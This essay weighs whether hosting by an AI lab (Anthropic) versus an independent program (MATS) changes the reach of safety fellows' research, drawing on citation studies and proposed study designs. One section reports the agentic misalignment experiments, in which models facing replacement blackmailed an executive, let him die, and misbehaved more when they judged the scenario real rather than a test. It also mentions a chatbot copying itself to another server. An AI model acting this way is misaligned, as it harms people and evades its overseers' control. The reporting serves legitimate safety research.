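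Mentors bring their research ideas and reputation to whichever program they work with, and sometimes a colleague who can run the experiment on Claude. Crediting these contributions to the host produces a gap between programs even when hosting has no effect. As an invented example, suppose papers with a senior author on the lab's staff average 80 citations under either host, and papers with an outside senior author average 40. If 90% of the lab-run papers and 30% of the MATS papers have a senior author on the lab's staff, the lab-run papers will average 76 citations and the MATS papers 52. Someone comparing the two programs would credit hosting with the 24-citation difference, which came entirely from who supervised the papers.

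If the real situation resembles this one, a fellow who cares about reach should give much more weight to the choice of mentor than to the choice of program. A laboratory that wants more safety research in its priority areas could lend more of its staff to MATS instead of running a fellowship. Funders who paid for more places at MATS would do little to increase reach unless laboratory researchers had time for the extra fellows. MATS would also depend on the laboratories more than the word "independent" suggests, because Anthropic could withdraw its mentors.

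The staff effect in that example could be partly a selection effect, though. MATS fellows and mentors rank each other, so the best-known mentors can probably get the fellows they want. A paper supervised by Perez may have wider reach because of Perez, or because the strongest fellow in the cohort wanted to work with him.

One part of a mentor's contribution, time, does belong to the host. Anthropic decides how many hours its researchers spend on fellows, and it may allow more for its own program than for MATS. Its staff were mentoring outsiders before 2025, so some of this supervision would exist without the company's fellowship. But Anthropic counted only about a dozen projects in the year before the announcement, and it has hosted 200 fellows since. If hosting persuaded the company to release that much of its researchers' time, many of those fellows would probably have had a different mentor,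 or none, without it.

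## Whether a laboratory's name and channels draw extra attention

If a fellow could have the same mentor, idea and models under either host, the most obvious thing a laboratory could still add is the announcement. Anthropic can publish a fellow's result on a website that journalists already follow, under a name their readers already know. The agentic misalignment study is a good test of how much that helps, because it got a lot of press coverage and outsiders could have run the experiment.

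### Blackmail in a simulated company

Agentic misalignment means that an AI agent acts against the organisation that deployed it, either to avoid being replaced or to pursue a goal. To look for it, the researchers invented a company, had a model handle its email, and let the model send messages on its own. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, traces the set-up to early runs in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 monitored the email of a fictional firm called Summit Bridge.

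*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, clearly describes the main scenario. The model's instructions told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was adopting a global outlook, that a newer model was about to replace the current one, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Other messages ruled out milder options by showing that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't have changed their minds. The model could accept failure or threaten to expose the executive.

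Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged whether each response was attempted blackmail. A text search for the right address and threatening words then checked that the model had sent the threat. The researchers counted a run as harmful only if it met both conditions. The headline rates come from 100 runs per model.

They tested 16 models, of which seven were versions of Claude and nine came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had no private access to its rivals' models, and by the time of the study anyone could download them or pay to use them.

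The table gives rates for six of the models, from Willison and from VentureBeat's *Anthropic study*. The last column covers a more extreme scenario, in which the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
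| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Willison reproduces the emergency results for ten models, seven of which let the executive die in more than half of the runs. (The researchers had dropped any model that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to want him dead.)

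The researchers acknowledged that the setup was artificial. When they removed the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Explicit orders not to endanger people or exploit private affairs cut one blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a variation that asked Claude to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The researchers also suspected a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because it is in the story.

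### How the result reached the press

The blackmail story was about a month old when the study came out. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and published a system card, a report on a new model's tests and risks. The tests included a version of the blackmail scenario. Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) the next day. The BBC also covered the story in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, which quoted a post on X by Aengus Lynch claiming that blackmail appeared "across all frontier models". Lynch later worked with reporters on the 16-model study.

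Anthropic released the full study and its code on 20 June. VentureBeat covered it that day and interviewed Lynch and Benjamin Wright, an Anthropic researcher and co-author. Three days later, Nolan (2025) reported it for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* and reminded readers of the earlier headlines about Claude. The German technology site Heise, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the local American television station Fox 29 also covered it. Fox 29's report, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, included Elon Musk's reaction, "Yikes". On 29 June, Fortune carried a story by Urbain (2025) for the news agency AFP, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, which again used Claude 4's blackmail as an example.

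Besides publishing the study on its website, Anthropic launched a product in May that reporters were going to cover anyway, and it had tested that product before release. When the study appeared in June, journalists already knew the story, and the news was that rival models did the same thing. An independent host could have published the study, but it would have had no product launch to draw reporters to the subject first.

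The result was also the kind that newspapers like, whoever publishes it. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes a comparable case from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems but trains no frontier models. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. The article objects that the transcripts show a human instructing the chatbot to care about its goal. Whether or not Hinton retold it fairly, Apollo's result reached a large public without a frontier laboratory as its author. But Hinton is even better known than Anthropic, so this isn't a clean example of a result spreading without a famous name.

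### Who got the credit

Anthropic lists agentic misalignment among its fellows' projects, but none of the following reports mentions the Fellows Program. Nolan credits only Anthropic and names no individual researcher. VentureBeat quotes Lynch as a PhD student and "external researcher", and EnterpriseAM, relaying an Axios interview, places him at University College London. A month earlier, the BBC wrote that he "describes himself on LinkedIn" as a safety researcher at Anthropic. *Good Models, Bad Choices* credits a team from Anthropic, University College London, MATS and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

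Since MATS is on that list, Anthropic's most dramatic fellowship result is at least partly independent, like the blockchain project. It is unclear which researchers were fellows, and in which program.

Readers mostly came away thinking that Anthropic's staff had done the work. This fits the idea that the laboratory's name drew the attention, but it would also happen if reporters had covered the study for its content and then chosen the shortest recognisable label. Anthropic also makes Claude, so a story about Claude blackmailing people would have included the company's name even if a university had run every experiment. Comparing two similar fellowship results about another company's model, one announced by Anthropic and the other by MATS, would help separate these explanations. Subliminal learning could nearly serve as one of the two, since its strongest results were in OpenAI's models,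 but it has no counterpart announced by a different organisation.

### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

The obvious comparison is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found without a frontier laboratory among their affiliations. Both results show commercial models turning unpleasant, and both include quotable answers, which in the emergent misalignment work are about enslaving humanity.

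The paper attracted a lot of follow-up research from OpenAI staff, fellows from both programs and university researchers, and evidently did not need a laboratory's name to do so.

Press attention is harder to compare, because there is no matched count of stories for the two results. The stories would be easy enough to count, but the totals would also reflect differences other than a laboratory's backing. Readers can understand blackmail by email without explanation, but they need to know what fine-tuning is to understand emergent misalignment. The emergent-misalignment paper also had a famous journal's name behind it once *Nature* had accepted it. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that a laboratory's backing isn't necessary for research attention, but almost no evidence about how much that backing adds to press attention.

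### Experiments with authors' names

Two real papers always differ in more than the laboratory named on them, so a difference in attention can't be attributed to the name alone. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving readers the same paper and showing the authors' names to only some of them.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a computer science conference on web search and data mining into two groups. Only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations. Two reviewers from each group assessed every paper.

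Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from well-known sources. The odds of a favourable review rose by a factor of 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A factor of 2.10 would raise an even chance of a favourable review to about 68%, and a 25% chance to about 41%.

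Reviewers at this conference first saw titles and abstracts and "bid" on the papers they wanted to review, and the bids influenced who got which paper. The reviewers who could see names may therefore have ended up with papers they already liked for other reasons. Tomkins and colleagues warn that the assignment of papers wasn't random, so the findings on the three factors are less secure than they would be in a fully randomised experiment.

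The bids may be more informative about reach than the scores. When bidding, reviewers decided what to read from a title, a short summary and (for half of them) a name. This is a small, artificial version of somebody scrolling through a list of new papers and opening the one from Anthropic. Reviewers who could see names favoured papers from top universities and top companies significantly more than the other group did. The complication about assignment doesn't affect this finding, because the two groups were random and bidding took place before any papers were assigned.

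Older experiments mostly point the same way. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Okike and colleagues worked with an orthopaedics journal to send 256 reviewers a fabricated manuscript, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who didn't. They all had the same manuscript, so its quality can't explain the difference.

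Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and obscure, invented institutions. Editors and reviewers recognized three as resubmissions, and the journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review. The rejection rate is striking, but the design is weaker because nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, and peer review is inconsistent anyway. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers independently, the results implied that repeating the selection would keep only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

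Rebecca Blank's experiment fits least well with the idea that prestige simply adds a bonus, which should help authors at the top institutions most. She randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Visible names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but helped those at middling institutions and outside academia.

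These experiments support the claim that, at least in computer science, a company's name on a paper can affect whether experts choose to read it and probably how they rate it. They don't measure citations, and none involved AI safety.

A laboratory's name can appear on a paper's title page even when the laboratory didn't host the fellowship. *Activation Oracles*, a MATS paper with Anthropic co-authors, would presumably get some of the same benefit from Anthropic's name as a paper from a fellowship Anthropic hosted.

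### Citations to company papers

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023), an observational study, compared a decade of AI papers with and without company authors, using a publication database and another that tracks mentions in the news, blogs and social media. Papers with company authors received significantly more citations and considerably more attention online.

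The advantage doesn't seem to be confined to a few very highly cited papers. In an earlier study by Hagendorff and Meding, which Färber and Tampakis summarise, company papers also had the higher median citation count among 10,000 papers from three leading conferences. But the gap between the most famous results from each side could still differ from the gap for typical authors, and the same could be true of fellowships.

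None of this isolates the effect of the company's name. Companies also have more computing power, work on popular topics, and hire researchers who are already well cited. Färber and Tampakis describe a study by Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 preprints, in which the citation advantage remained after accounting for the year, the topic and the number of institutions involved. Those controls rule out some alternative explanations, but not the quality of the researchers or their equipment. Hartmann and Henkel found no significantly higher citation counts for company papers among 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016. Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation habits may have changed since then.

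Their data came from a database downloaded in July 2021, well before any frontier laboratory hosted a safety fellowship. Safety research may also differ from AI research in general, because many of its readers work at the same few organisations and would see each other's papers anyway.

### Promotion on social media

A laboratory can also tell more people that a paper exists. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two X users who regularly post links to new machine-learning papers for a large audience. The researchers paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal, also matching on the number of authors, the authors' citation records and the similarity of the abstracts.

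Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the papers paired with them. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The two men usually posted within a week of a paper's release, and half the time within a day, so they weren't simply picking papers that were already popular.

They could still have been picking papers that were going to become popular. Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for this with the scores that reviewers had given the papers. A post on X shouldn't change a review score, so if shared papers also scored better with reviewers, that difference must come from the papers themselves, and the researchers subtracted it:

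*effect = (C − R for shared papers) − (C − R for unshared papers)*

Here *C* is the share of papers with high citation counts and *R* is the share with high review scores. For example, suppose 60% of shared papers and 40% of unshared ones are highly cited, and 52% and 48%, respectively, have high review scores. The effect is (60 − 52) − (40 − 48) = 16 percentage points, compared with 20 before the correction.

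Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller, but all remained clearly above zero. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that sharing helps the most-cited papers least. In relative terms it may help them most, since only about one paper in ten reaches the top tenth, and an extra 9 points could more than double that chance.

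The causal interpretation relies on a weak assumption, that review scores capture whatever made the two men choose a paper. Reviewers are supposed to reward soundness, but a paper can be exciting without being especially sound. If AK is good at spotting papers that people will talk about, this method will attribute to his posts some of the attention those papers would have received anyway.

Randomised trials avoid the problem by choosing at random which papers to promote. Weissburg and colleagues cite two, by Tonia and colleagues in 2016 and by Branch and colleagues in 2023, which found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Both come from other fields, and Weissburg and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers use X more heavily and that the two accounts they studied have far larger audiences than earlier studies had examined, so one might expect only a small effect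 in the trials. Their own study found a substantial effect in the field most like AI safety, but its design was weaker.

Weissburg and colleagues also excluded accounts that mainly promote their owners' work. A company announcing a paper by its own fellows is promoting its own work, and readers may discount the announcement in a way they wouldn't discount a recommendation from AK. But AK might notice a paper because Anthropic announced it. An independent fellow whose paper AK shared would then have much of the same advantage without a laboratory's help.

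### Press coverage without research use

A sceptic about publicity can grant all the coverage of agentic misalignment and reply that newspapers don't cite, extend or deploy anything.

Some of the coverage supports this reply. Çelebi (2025) wrote in *Anthropic finds* that 96% of top AI models chose blackmail, but 96% was the rate at which particular models did so. Nolan wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%, although a chart caption in VentureBeat gives a range that goes down to 65%. These mistakes are small, but a reader who believes them is no closer to using the research. *Good Models, Bad Choices* got the details right and concluded that the behaviour was a corner case, because producing it took a skilled team and nobody had seen it in ordinary use.

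Agentic misalignment did get attention beyond the news, though. LawAI, a legal research organisation, published a commentary that uses the blackmail experiment as evidence in an argument about rogue AI. Willison describes SnitchBench, a test by Theo Browne inspired by the earlier Claude 4 system card. The researchers also released their code, so other people could run the scenario on newer models. Counting the later papers that did so would show whether this amounts to lasting research use. Releasing the code probably affects that count more than the headlines do, and a MATS fellow can put code on GitHub as easily as a laboratory can.

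Publicity might also increase citations indirectly, because researchers read the news and may open a paper after seeing a headline. The bidding experiment and the study of AK and Komatsuzaki make this plausible. But this would mean that citations depend on attention among researchers, so a post that reaches ten thousand people in machine learning could bring a paper more citations than a television segment that reaches a million viewers.

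### What the laboratory gains

The fellowship results also bring the laboratory publicity, and some people in AI safety object to this. They worry that a company racing to build more capable models gains a reputation for responsibility from work done largely by outsiders on temporary stipends. They call this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Critics have pointed particularly to the unsupervised elicitation paper, because a method for training models without human labels makes them more capable whether or not it makes them safer.

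The coverage of agentic misalignment gives the concern some substance. VentureBeat's article contrasted Anthropic's transparency with how little other developers publish about their safety testing, and it made no mention of a fellowship. (It also advertised a forthcoming appearance by Anthropic's product lead at VentureBeat's own event.)

Defenders of the program answer that the mentors sincerely care about safety, that most of the projects clearly aim at it, and that MATS also produces research with several possible uses. They also say the accusation attacks the researchers' motives without evidence. The critics reply that a company's incentives can influence which questions seem worth asking, even if the people who choose the questions are sincere, and that those people may never notice.

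Agentic misalignment is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, since Anthropic published it even though Claude Opus 4 had the joint highest blackmail rate. However, Anthropic emphasised that rival models behaved similarly, which made the result embarrassing for the whole industry, so the case is consistent with either view. A better test would be whether Anthropic promotes fellows' results that embarrass only Anthropic as vigorously as those that flatter it or embarrass everyone.

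If the critics are right about the incentive, the laboratory has a reason to publicise its fellows that MATS lacks, and that publicity would account for some of their extra reach. Fellows whose results suit the company would appear on its website and in interviews, while fellows with equally good but less convenient results might get about as much publicity as they would have had at MATS.

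## What the published outcome figures can and cannot compare

A handful of famous papers can't show how an ordinary project fares under each host. Anthropic and MATS both publish figures for all their fellows, which would be a better basis for comparison, but the two programs count different things.

### The programs' own figures

| | Anthropic | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | more than 200 fellows since early 2025 | the last four years |
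| Research output | over 65% of fellows have published work | more than 215 publications |
| Citations | none given | more than 17,000, with an h-index of 59 |
| Careers | over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full time | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security |

Anthropic gives the share of its fellows who have published, while MATS gives totals for the whole program, and nobody outside can convert one into the other. For example, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, had three MATS fellows on its team. It would count as three published fellows under Anthropic's method but as one publication under MATS's.

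The career figures aren't comparable either. The 75% for MATS includes fellows who go on to work on safety at Anthropic, Redwood or a university, but the 35% for Anthropic excludes fellows who go to Redwood.

In a job listing with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. (Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the same figure for the first cohort alone.) The rate may have fallen to 65% because many recent fellows are still writing up their work. For example, if 80 of 100 early fellows and 50 of 100 recent ones had published, the combined rate would be 65%. The program also grew very quickly, which may have made it harder to give every fellow a project that worked. A breakdown by cohort would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic doesn't provide one.

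The wording also changed from "papers" to "published work", with the circuit-tracing software given as one example. MATS's definition of an output is at least as broad. Its research list includes an essay on how to distribute wealth once machines do most of the work and a website that forecasts AI progress. Forecasting websites and conference papers are cited at very different rates. Some outputs, such as the blockchain project, appear on both programs' lists, so adding the two records together would count them twice.

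### Why 79 citations isn't typical

The 215 MATS publications have 17,000 citations, a mean of about 79 each, but most have fewer than that. Their h-index of 59 means that no more than 59 of them have 60 or more citations. At least 156 therefore have 59 or fewer, so the median is at most 59 and could be much lower.

The same figures give a minimum for how concentrated the citations are. The 156 publications outside the top 59 can have at most 59 citations each, or 9,204 in total. That leaves at least 7,796 for the top 59, an average of about 132 each. The real distribution is almost certainly more lopsided, since this calculation assumes that every paper outside the top 59 has the full 59 citations.

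A few individual counts show the top of the range. MATS lists the 2023 paper on steering Llama 2 with 671 citations. The refusal paper had over 400 when Nanda wrote about it, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had 331 by March 2026. These three papers are about 1.4% of the publications and have roughly 8% of the citations. (The counts come from different dates, so the second percentage is approximate.)

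A paper's age affects its citation count just as much. The 2024 paper by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, which tests ways of measuring how well sparse autoencoders work, had 53 citations by March 2026. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, addresses a closely related problem but came out much later, and it had no citations by May 2026. Researchers may find it less useful, but a paper this new would have about zero citations either way. MATS's larger recent cohorts keep adding new papers to the total, which temporarily lowers the mean even if the quality of the work stays the same.

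Correcting for age would require looking up when each paper first appeared, because the dates on MATS's pages aren't reliable publication dates. One page lists the 2023 steering paper under August 2026, and in early October 2026 the research list already had entries dated as late as 8 December.

The fellowship's share of the total is also unclear. MATS describes the listed projects as having emerged from the program, a description that could cover work a fellow finished months later with a new employer's support. Many papers have only one MATS fellow among a long list of authors. A study comparing AI agents with human experts at machine-learning tasks has 23 authors and 53 citations, and MATS credits one fellow on it. The sycophancy paper has one fellow among 19 authors. Dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors could understate the fellowship's contribution, since a fellow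 might have done most of the work.

Finally, the total combines MATS cohorts with very different acceptance rates. A comment from inside MATS, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, puts the rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The older papers have had the most time to collect citations, and they came from the cohorts that were easiest to get into. Comparing MATS's whole record with Anthropic's newer one would therefore confuse the effect of the host with the effects of the papers' age and the fellows' strength.

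### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs, including MATS and Anthropic's, and posted the results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. None had published a comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome.

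The auditor pointed out that these programs score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need to compare fellows with rejected applicants. Without that comparison, a program that admits people who would have succeeded anyway will take credit for their success. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor took this as a sign that many fellows were determined enough to have found another way into the field.

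That inference is reasonable but fairly weak. Willingness to work unpaid shows motivation, but a motivated person might still have written a much worse paper without a mentor.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argued that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a good safety organisation. This answers reasonably well the claim that MATS fellows would otherwise have taken such jobs. It is weaker against the possibility that they would have joined another fellowship, such as Anthropic's, which pays considerably more.

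Kidd also cited the alumni survey, which was about two years old. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In answer to a separate question about speed, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The 78% combines two quite different answers, "probably" and "possibly", and the published figure doesn't show how many people chose each. Someone who chose "possibly" may still think the paper would most likely have happened anyway. The response rate was 46%, so if the 78% covers everyone who replied, about 36% of all alumni are known to have given one of these answers (0.46 × 78%). Depending on how the other 54% would have answered, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Alumni who thought the program had changed their lives may have been more likely to reply,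 which would put the true share below 78%, but nobody has checked this.

Even if everyone had responded, the survey would not show whether the host affects a paper's reach. Respondents considered what would have happened without MATS, when they might have had no mentor and no funding. Someone could truthfully answer that their paper would "probably" not have existed without MATS, while believing that Anthropic's program would have produced the same paper with the same number of readers.

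Better evidence may exist in private. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published the results. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff, reports that the funder's surveys and conversations suggest earlier programs of this sort had large effects. But it describes talking to people who work on AI risk now, so anyone who did a fellowship, got nothing from it and left the field would be easy to miss.

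Some people who replied to the audit thought it defined success too narrowly. A program can be useful by getting someone hired sooner or by saving employers from sorting through applications, and neither benefit would necessarily show up in the reach of a paper. A study of reach would need different outcomes from the ones the auditor proposed, which were primarily whether people were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, and secondarily publication.

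### Matching papers

One possible study would try to match each paper from Anthropic's program with a MATS paper that has the same mentor and topic and first appeared in the same month. There should be plenty of candidates, because many people mentor in both programs. Papers that credit both hosts would go in a separate group.

The researchers would then measure reach when each paper reached the same age:

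*estimated effect of the host = average of (reach of the Anthropic paper − reach of its MATS match)*

Researchers would have to compare citations, follow-up research and press coverage separately, because an average across the three could hide an effect on press coverage alone. For citations, they could use the count 12 months after the paper first appeared. For follow-up research, people would have to judge which later papers depend on the result, ideally without knowing which program hosted the original. For press coverage, they could count news stories by different outlets in the first 30 days, treating a reprinted agency story as one.

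The researchers should publish these rules before they count anything. Otherwise, if the gap looks better at 18 months, they could too easily convince themselves that 18 months had always been the sensible age to use.

To illustrate matching with invented numbers, suppose mentors X and Y each supervise fellows in both a lab-run program and an independent one, and each program has produced 20 papers.

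| Mentor | Age of paper | Lab-run papers | Average citations | Independent papers | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | two years | 12 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| X | one year | 4 | 34 | 4 | 30 |
| Y | two years | 2 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| Y | one year | 2 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| All | | 20 | 52 | 20 | 30 |

Papers from the lab-run program average 22 more citations than independent ones. Among mentor X's papers, the gap is 16.5 (56.5 versus 40), and among mentor Y's it is about 8. Between papers with the same mentor and the same age, the gap is 4 in every row. The other 18 citations came from the lab-run program having more of X's papers and more old ones.

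Comparing papers of the same age might well widen the gap. MATS ran its first full cohort almost three years before Anthropic's first fellows started, so its oldest papers have had much longer to be cited. Comparing raw citation counts today could therefore make Anthropic's papers look worse than they are.

Matching papers by mentor and topic also removes some effects that a laboratory might deserve credit for. If Anthropic's program leads its researchers to supervise more people or pitch better questions, this comparison will leave out those benefits. It would estimate only what the host adds through money, access, support and publicity for a given mentor and topic. That is narrower than the laboratory's full effect, but close to what a fellow choosing between two offers from the same mentor would want to know.

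Mentors could still spoil the comparison by saving their best ideas for one program. A mentor who works in both could easily prevent this by writing down two ideas that seem about equally promising and tossing a coin to decide which one to pitch at Anthropic and which at MATS. Fellows could still turn either idea down, so the experiment wouldn't be perfect, but the mentor's preference would no longer determine which idea went to which program.

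### Following applicants who just missed out

Matching papers can't deal with differences between the fellows who wrote them. The audit suggested a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of an admissions cutoff. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used the same approach in 2018 to study early-career research grants. If a program admits everyone who scores 70 or above, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, and only one of them gets the fellowship. So any sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff should come from the program:

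*effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it*

This works only if scores are somewhat noisy, and there is some evidence that they are. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

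The outcomes have to cover everyone in the comparison, including people who never published. Comparing only people who published would reintroduce the selection problem, because a rejected applicant who wrote a paper alone is likely to be unusually capable.

A study of applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected would estimate what MATS adds compared with whatever they did next. To study the effect of the host, the most useful applicants are those who applied to both programs, narrowly missed Anthropic's and went to MATS. Comparing them with applicants whom Anthropic narrowly accepted would come close to changing the host while keeping the person the same. They are also the hardest to find, because identifying them requires both programs' records. The programs collected that information to choose fellows, so they would need applicants' consent or some other legal basis to use it for research.

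MATS poses a further difficulty because it has no single cutoff. Offers depend on each mentor's own ranking, so one mentor's seventh choice might get in while another's third choice doesn't. A researcher could use the cutoff in the central tests, or treat each mentor's ranking as a separate small competition, though each comparison might then involve only two or three people.

A staff member at another program, ML4Good, raised an objection that applies particularly to reach. In his experience, the best three people in a group of fifteen often matter more than the other twelve together, and they were never close to being rejected. A near-miss study would measure the program's effect on the fifteenth person but not on the top three. The auditor answered a similar worry from a different commenter by arguing that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found an AI safety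 job without a fellowship, so a program may make the biggest difference near the cutoff.

Both points could be right. But because a few papers receive so many of the citations, an estimate for borderline applicants may do little to explain where the famous results come from.

Random admission would avoid some of these problems, and a commenter urged MATS to try it for one cohort. Kidd objected that AI is progressing too fast to spend a cohort on weaker fellows, that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that mentors are volunteers who won't work with people they didn't choose. The auditor replied that these are reasons to use old application records, which wouldn't disturb anyone.

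Kidd's first objection is weaker when comparing hosts. If Anthropic and MATS randomly split the applicants they both wanted, each of those applicants would still get a fellowship. They might object to random assignment, though, because the two fellowships pay differently.

### How many fellows a study would need

Small cohorts make all of these designs imprecise. As a rule of thumb, a study that compares two groups needs about

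*people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²*

to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Take the share of people who publish, and suppose that it is around half, which makes the standard deviation 0.5. Detecting a difference of 15 percentage points would then take about 178 people on each side of the cutoff. With 30 on each side, the study would reliably detect only a difference of about 37 points. A regression discontinuity needs more people still, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score.

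One cohort may have only thirty applicants who narrowly missed admission. A study that small could easily find no significant difference even if the program helped a great deal, and a careless reader would conclude that the program doesn't work.

Matched papers do somewhat better, because pairing removes some of the variation. The rule becomes

*pairs ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ effect)²*

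Citation counts are so skewed that researchers would normally take their logarithms, which turns the effect into a ratio. If the differences in log citations within pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2, one paper would often have two or three times the citations of the other for reasons unrelated to the host. The study would then need about 24 pairs to detect a doubling of citations and about 70 to detect a 50% increase. The 1.2 figure is an assumption, and real pairs could vary more.

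Anthropic's figures imply that roughly 130 fellows have published something. At two fellows per paper, that is about 65 papers, many of which will lack a close match at MATS or be less than a year old. If the matches were good, a study done now could probably detect a doubling in reach. It would probably miss a 50% increase, even though that would matter to most people choosing between the programs.

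The audit's remedy for small numbers was to pool several programs. Pooling works well for testing whether fellowships help at all, but comparing hosts requires more fellows from laboratories, and nearly all of those so far are Anthropic's. OpenAI's first cohort finishes in February 2027, so most of its papers couldn't have 12-month citation counts until 2028.
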